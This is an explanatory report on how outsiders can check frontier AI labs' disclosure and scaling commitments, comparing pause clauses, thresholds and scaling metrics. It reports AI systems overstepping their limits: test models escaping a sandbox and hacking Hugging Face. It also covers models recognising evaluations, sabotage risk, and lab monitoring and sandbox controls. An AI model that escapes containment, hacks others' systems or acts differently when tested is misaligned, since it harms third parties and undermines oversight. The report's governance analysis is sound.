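# Checking AI labs' promises of transparency and controlled scaling

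## What labs promise and why outsiders want proof

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, all five have publicly promised to disclose information about their models and tests and, in varying terms, to hold back more capable models until the right safeguards are ready. (A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as securing a model against theft, monitoring its actions or training it to refuse dangerous requests.) Most of these promises began as voluntary ones, and each company usually holds the records that would show whether it kept its promises. Governments, researchers, customers and rival labs therefore need a way to check from outside.

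### How a frontier model is made and used

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors slightly. The lab repeats this step a vast number of times on a very large computer. Nobody writes in the model's abilities one by one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the result is "grown more than designed". He describes the big training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

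Next the lab draws out the abilities the network gained in pretraining. The main technique is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Pachocki gives an example in OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-4 turned out to be good at working through problems in written steps, and OpenAI then deliberately trained for that ability, which led to today's reasoning models. More recent OpenAI models became strikingly capable at hacking and mathematics once their pretraining reached a certain quality, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would.

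This unpredictability shapes what labs promise. A lab cannot reasonably promise never to build a model with some dangerous ability, because it does not know what the next training run will produce. It can promise to test for the ability and to stop if it finds it. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared the situation to each new model of car having some chance of spontaneously acquiring a rocket boost.

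A lab's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's staff or systems, for instance to write code or run research, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research (which includes both pretraining and RL), internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

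The public sees only the last stage, release, but the danger starts earlier. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), separated the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one, since it could be stolen or could escape during internal use. That was hypothetical in 2023, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A promise about release alone would not have covered this incident.

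### Two kinds of promise

A transparency promise states what a lab will disclose, to whom and when. For example, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to publish a model card for each significant new model, describing its capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. A lab may also promise to show something only to a regulator or to an outside evaluator (a separate organisation that tests the lab's models or reviews its evidence).

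In a controlled scaling promise, a lab sets out the conditions that must hold before it takes its next step towards a more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains two typical promises, each tied to a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which OpenAI requires stronger protection. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

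A controlled scaling promise has the form "if the model can do X, then safeguard Y comes before step Z". To check one, an outsider needs to know what the tests for X found, whether Y was working, and when Z happened. Outsiders normally learn these things only if the lab discloses them. If a lab never says when its staff began using a model, for example, nobody outside can tell whether the safeguard was ready by then. Outsiders can therefore check a controlled scaling promise only to the extent that the lab also makes and keeps promises of transparency. Anthropic's first policy included transparency and procedural measures meant to make compliance with its other commitments verifiable. Later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation.

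A lab can keep a promise of transparency without controlling its scaling. For example, it could publish a frank account of a dangerous model and release the model the same day. It could also hold a model back without telling anyone, which might be good for safety but would give its rivals no reason to do the same.

### From the first commitments to the calls for a slower pace

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, they agreed to measures including new security testing, protection of model weights and "transparency reports" on what their systems could do and where their use was appropriate. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements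 with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* adds that independent experts would do part of the testing. The commitments were mostly about disclosure and security, and none included a condition under which a company would stop development.

Anthropic set such a condition two months later in its RSP, which took effect on September 19, 2023. The company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to meet its own safety procedures. The general idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team also advised Anthropic on the text. That team is now the independent organisation METR.

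The RSP was the first safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. Others followed, especially after May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul committed to publish one. By December 2025 four more companies had joined them and twelve frameworks were public, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has also obliged large developers to write, publish and follow one.)

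The twelve frameworks in METR's comparison differ in what they would halt. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for halting development only, and Cohere had neither. Since a model can do harm before it is released, a framework that can stop a launch but not a training run leaves out a good deal. All twelve also provided for their own revision. Anthropic has revised its framework often, and the version history kept by Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite. Anyone checking a promise therefore has to find out which version was in force at the time.

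In 2026 the public argument moved from individual frameworks to the speed of the whole industry. In July 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacked such tools and that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On September 6 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (getting models to act as intended, and checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

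Six days later Anthropic's chief executive made much the same argument in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had thought slowing down made little sense when others proposed it in 2023, but he argued that AI's growing role in building its own successors, together with the Hugging Face incident, had changed the case for it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within a nine-hour period, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace.

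They endorsed something looser than it sounded. Amodei says pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm it. He says outright that it does not mean halting training. He made one firm commitment, to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would do the same, but gave no date. Elon Musk said only "Dario is right", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path forward and tied it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Of the four, only Amodei and Altman said something that an outsider could later hold them to. Both promised access, and neither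 named a speed. Pachocki came closer to that in November, when he proposed that the industry adopt common limits, based partly on a measure of pretraining quality, that labs would commit not to cross until their ability to monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI did not announce a limit of its own with the proposal.

### Why a lab's word is weak evidence

AI labs hold the test results, training logs and internal messages that help show whether they have kept their promises. OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training, and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This may well be accurate, but the public has very little to inspect when a model isn't released.

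The lab also picks the tests and decides what the results mean. When OpenAI published figures for its pretraining progress, it calculated them on its own internal codebase, so nobody else can rerun them. Pachocki's reason is fair, since this is the dataset OpenAI relies on most, and he concedes that comparison across labs is difficult. The problem is sharper when a lab judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To its credit, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wasn't relying entirely on that judgement. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, top management can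 approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The lab also has a stake in the answer, because a test result below a threshold can let it ship the product sooner and with fewer restrictions. Calls for restraint can serve a lab's interests too. TheWrap cites critics who think the rules Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic and hold back smaller competitors, and The Indian Express pointed out that he made his appeal while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that anyone is insincere, but it is a reason to give a lab's favourable account of itself less weight than the same account from someone with nothing to gain.

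Even an honest lab could publish a reassuring result that is false. Pachocki writes that as models surpass people on more and more tasks, it becomes harder to know exactly how capable they are, and he expects future models to be better at recognising when they are being tested.

Rival labs need proof as much as the public does. When each company fears that the others will race ahead, one lab's promise to slow down will persuade its rivals to do the same only if they can verify it. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

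### Four questions to ask of any promise

It helps to split the question of whether a lab kept its word into four, because the answers can differ. Was the promise clear, did the lab keep it, was the lab's evidence true, and did keeping the promise make anyone safer?

A small case from 2024 shows the difference. After a year under its first RSP, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the lapses it found. The policy called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished the latest round three days late, though it also found that the policy defined the interval ambiguously. Some of the evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. This made the evidence itself less reliable, because a model can score below a threshold either because it lacks the ability or because the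 testers failed to draw it out, and the published score doesn't show which. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the evaluations had greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

Anthropic, again assessing itself, judged that the lapses posed minimal safety risk. It said the three extra days had produced better evaluations. If so, meeting the deadline would have made the evidence slightly worse. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That reason is defensible, but the change also made the promise easier to keep.

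The question about safety is the hardest of the four, because slowing down does not automatically make AI safer. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Amodei worries that Chinese labs could catch up if American ones slow down, and he insists that the time gained has to go into alignment work. A lab could clearly promise to wait six months, keep the promise and document it honestly, but if it spent the time on product features, its next model would be about as dangerous as it would have been without the wait.

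## How a staged scaling commitment is built, clause by clause

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls controlled scaling "responsible capability scaling" and includes readiness to pause in its definition. But the wording of such promises varies a lot, so two labs can both say they would pause while committing to very different things.

An outsider can check a promise only if some possible event would count as breaking it. "We will scale responsibly" rules out nothing. "We will not let staff use a new model until an outside team has tested it" rules out something definite, and anyone who learned the two dates could say whether the lab had kept it. Seven questions help to turn a clause into a claim of that kind:

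- Whom does the clause bind? A recommendation to "the industry" binds nobody in particular.
- What triggers it? The trigger may be a test score, a calendar date or a judgement about overall risk.
- Who measures the trigger? Usually the lab does.
- What must the lab then do? Halting a training run costs far more than writing a report about it.
- By when? If the deadline runs from the lab's own "determination", the clock starts only when the lab decides that it does.
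- What evidence must the lab publish?
- Who may waive the clause or rewrite it, and must they do so in public?

A rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 does well on most of these. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors send any likely violation of a critical security boundary to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The rule therefore specifies a responsible group, a trigger, an action and a deadline. But although this makes clear what would count as a breach, outsiders have no way to detect one because the alerts and logs stay inside OpenAI.

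### Three pause clauses compared

The pause clause in Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, had an exception. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

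The Seoul promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, is broader and shorter. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Version 3 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no general pause clause. The closest is a commitment, in an appendix about competitors, that applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. The table uses the wording of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

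| Question | First RSP (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | RSP version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Each signatory | Anthropic |
| What triggers it? | Scaling outpaces Anthropic's ability to meet its safety procedures | Safeguards cannot keep a model's risks below the company's thresholds | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
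| Who measures the trigger? | Anthropic | The company | Anthropic, which must also judge its rivals' progress |
| What must then happen? | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Do not develop or deploy the model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| By when? | Before the next capability level, with tests every three months | No deadline | No deadline, and the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
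| What must the company publish? | A model card for each significant new model | Information on how it carries out the commitments, minus sensitive material | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Who may waive or rewrite it? | Anthropic, with an emergency exception in a footnote | Each company, by revising its own thresholds | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

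(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from the shareholders that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.)

To show that Anthropic had broken the 2023 clause, an outsider would have had to establish that a model had reached a given level, that the safeguards for that level were not ready, and that Anthropic kept scaling anyway. These facts are hard to obtain, but they all concern Anthropic's own models and conduct. Under the 2026 clause, the outsider would also have to show that Anthropic had clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models and still believed it was in the lead, a belief no outsider can observe. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether one of these scenarios applies.

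The Seoul promise is too loosely worded for anyone to catch a company breaking it in a particular training run. But a reader can check from published text alone whether a signatory has written a framework that could carry it out. In METR's comparison, four signatories (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had no conditions for halting development.

Anthropic also signed at Seoul, and rewriting the RSP did not cancel that commitment. Under version 3, the company can go ahead even if it judges the absolute risk from systems like its own to be high, provided it explains why its own contribution is small given what other labs are doing. That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop or deploy above a threshold of intolerable risk. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds, including relative to its rivals. If that is right, the Seoul promise requires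 very little beyond what each company chooses for itself.

### From fixed numbers to judgement

Anthropic loosened the 2023 text in stages. The first RSP required it to test models every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and the next threshold. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the other two figures with more general requirements, such as matching the effort that a likely adversary would put in. It also replaced fixed, pre-approved tests with an overall case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. Those are decent reasons, but the change also removed most of the dates and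 numbers that an outsider could have used to check compliance.

The emergency exception also became broader. It had previously required an extreme emergency. In the second version, Williams and Freund note, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

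The threshold for automated AI research has moved the most. Until February 2026, the next threshold was a model that could fully do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the most relevant risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic dropped this threshold two weeks after admitting it was hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. It kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

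Readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities, then revised the definition again in July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

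Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year labs use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two such years of growth fit into one, and effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

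In July Anthropic also decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stayed flat or fell because other sources of progress were drying up. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case Anthropic sees a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. But an AI could then be doing a very large share of a lab's research without crossing the threshold, and judging whether it is doing so depends on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

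Anthropic also uses this definition to decide which models are "highly capable". Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model, and both of Anthropic's commitments to delay development because of what competitors are doing have the same condition.

### What Anthropic promises in version 3

The new policy centres on a table with two columns of safeguards. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The four thresholds are help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

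For known weapons, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match its recommendations to the industry. It promises to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards.) For novel weapons, Anthropic considers stronger measures necessary than it will promise on its own. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security of roughly the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength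 to more uses and to advise policymakers.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It says it will grade its own progress and "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it could not reach it. The company keeps old roadmaps online, so readers can see when a goal has changed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easy to mark as done, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the quality of the work.

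Risk reports matter more. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each must describe the tests, the safeguards and how well they work, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also report any noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report. A checker can then compare what Anthropic said it was doing in one report with what it says it did in the next.

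If Anthropic determines that a model only its staff can use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than anything it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. A lab that took three months to reach that view could therefore let its staff use the model for four months before publishing the analysis, without breaking its promise.

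Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must approve it too. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. The public gets a redacted version, though since July Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists.

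Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, its board or the Trust make that call. When a review does happen, the terms are fairly good. The reviewer sees all or nearly all of the report, may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and apart from confidential information can publish what it likes, including criticism of the company. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer. That is a real improvement on the February text, since it gives somebody other than management a way to start one. (Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require outside review, but it has run pilots.)

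The appendix on competitors describes three situations. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that case, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

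None of these covers the situation that most worries Anthropic, in which several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless. In that case, the company has no duty to delay. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway, but a checker has no way to verify that it kept such a promise.

### The dispute over pausing alone

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused development to build safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. It says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

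There were also practical reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic said that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study finished. It would be hard to persuade rivals or governments to join a pause on that evidence. Some of the higher safeguards may also be beyond any single company. RAND considers its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably need help from the national security community.

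Williams and Freund also report an argument about incentives. If crossing a threshold forces a company into a very expensive pause, the company has a reason not to find that it has crossed one. Removing the penalty might therefore produce more honest reports.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and that if the company can rewrite the promise before then, it restrains the company very little. The history gives them some support. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It explained that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question. That may well be true, but Anthropic changed the requirement just as it came due. It also removed the automated research threshold within two weeks of admitting that it could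 barely rule out having crossed it, although the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered some of the same ground as the affirmative case. The company says openly that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it can't be accused of breaking the pause clause, but there is no way to find out whether it would have kept it.

Williams and Freund take the complaint about trust seriously. They think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. They also think that removing the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they do not expect the same effect from a risk report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead. They also worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse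 to weaken their own policies without adding any new disclosure.

Still, their overall view became more favourable as they studied the text. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the exception had always made the clause conditional. In their account, the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had none, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They prefer an honest statement of that position to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the risk reports and the roadmap. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

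The collective-action argument is a good reason to make a pause depend on what other labs do, but it doesn't justify making Anthropic the only judge of whether that condition holds. It also doesn't explain why the company promised so little of what it could easily do alone. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain level, and neither would put Anthropic far behind other labs. Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

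How much a lab loses by pausing alone is still mostly guesswork. OpenAI paused part of its RL training for two weeks in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so short pauses are possible. But that is weak evidence about the open-ended kind Anthropic had in mind, where a lab might have to wait for security that does not exist yet. Common limits like those Pachocki proposed in November would avoid the problem of pausing alone, if each lab could verify that the others were observing them.

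### Thresholds and gates at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains a stronger halt clause than anything left in the RSP. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The clause is weak because OpenAI writes that standard and can satisfy this part of the clause by finishing a document. A separate requirement, that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, is a stronger constraint, but OpenAI also judges whether it has been met. It is also unclear whether "further development" means the model in question or the whole line of research.

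OpenAI's exception for careless rivals is better designed than Anthropic's was. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. But it must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and share information to support its claim, so an outsider who saw weaker safeguards and no announcement would have found a breach.

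The halt clause became relevant in practice in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold, the first the company had placed at that level. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the pause with the framework's commitment to stop at Critical. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it could not rule the danger out, since waiting for proof would have taken another three and a half weeks.

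A lab can also underestimate a model's capabilities, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had thought the model was less capable than it was (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a safeguard begins at a capability threshold and the lab's estimate is too low, the safeguard never switches on, even though the lab has not knowingly broken any rule.

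Constantin also reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite eleven days after it stopped being able to rule that level out. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law.

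The old levels were still in use in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the GPT-6.2 system card, which places both released models at Critical for cybersecurity and Astra also at High for self-improvement. OpenAI has therefore released models above a level at which its 2025 text calls for a halt. This need not be a breach, because the halt ends once the right safeguards exist. To determine whether it was, an outsider would want to see the Critical standard and the date OpenAI adopted it.

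The trigger for OpenAI's stage gates is an event rather than a score. A safety review has to come before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, so nobody needs to argue about whether the model is dangerous enough to require one. The gate before internal use probably matters most, because after it staff can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls.

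The standard a model has to meet to pass is less definite. OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It says its determinations "may be" reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who recommend safeguards, though a checker would much prefer "must be". The public can also see only one of the two gates, the release, because the date when internal use starts isn't widely known.

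A safety case could make those reviews easier to judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. The lab has to lay out its reasoning as well as its test scores, so a reviewer can look for the weak step. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier RL run continues, but in September 2026 it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

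Some of the accompanying guidelines would help an investigator a good deal. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists keeping unalterable records of what AI agents did, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and blocking further progress past set limits, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. The guidelines cover only RL training, though, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also presented them as early best practices that it expected to change, so a lab that ignored one would not have broken a promise. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, a firmer claim that somebody with access could test.

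Google DeepMind's framework puts more weight on who decides. Under its 2025 wording, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Three internal councils are listed as examples, introduced with "such as", so an outsider cannot tell which of them has to approve the plan. METR counted Google DeepMind among the labs with conditions for halting both development and deployment, so the response can include a halt, but the sentence about alert thresholds promises only an approved plan, whatever it contains.

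## Choosing a measure of scaling

Any limit on scaling, including the common limits Pachocki proposed in November 2026, needs a quantity to limit. Nobody can directly measure how much harm a model could do, whether through misuse or by acting on its own, so every proposal relies on a substitute measure. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Another is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. A benchmark index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, and a dangerous-capability test checks for one harmful ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

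A lab can calculate compute before a training run starts and can watch log-perplexity fall during the run. It needs a working model for the other two measures, and by then somebody could already steal the model or lose control of it.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Who can measure it | How a lab could obey only the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training effort | Better algorithms and help from other models | The lab exactly, outsiders roughly | Spread the work over several models, each under the limit |
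| Log-perplexity | The quality of pretraining, including better algorithms | Gains from reasoning, RL and tools | Anyone with both the base model and the test text | Stop pretraining at the limit and put the remaining effort into RL |
| Benchmark index | General skill at tasks | Skills that no benchmark covers | Anyone after release, only the lab before | Test with a small budget or weak tools |
| Dangerous-capability test | One specific danger | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | The lab and whoever it lets in | Make little effort to draw the ability out |

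### Training compute

A training run's compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the useful speed of each chip. Microsoft pretrained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Assuming a round figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone can do this calculation for a lab that discloses its chips and training dates, and outsiders can sometimes estimate both from physical evidence.

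*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as a first filter. A regulator would use it to pick out models that deserve closer testing, then choose safeguards based on the test results. A hard limit requires compute to track capability much more closely, and it has already failed to do so once. Each new GPT model used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. But GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so a limit set at the predecessor's level would not have stopped it.

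A limit could also count RL, but a model doesn't learn the same amount from RL compute as from pretraining compute. *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* compares the two in bits of information. If a model gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 100,000, seeing that word in pretraining provides up to 16.6 bits. In RL, the model has to guess and learns only whether it was right. Its guess is nearly always wrong, so an average attempt provides at most about 0.0002 bits. Once the model succeeds half the time, each method provides at most one bit per answer, but an RL attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens before the model gets any signal. A combined total of FLOP is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

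A lab can also use compute on one model to improve another. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis about Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had trained but never released. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's outputs. Anthropic probably did this because smaller models are cheaper to run. But under a limit on each model's own training run, none of the compute used on Opus would have counted towards Sonnet's limit.

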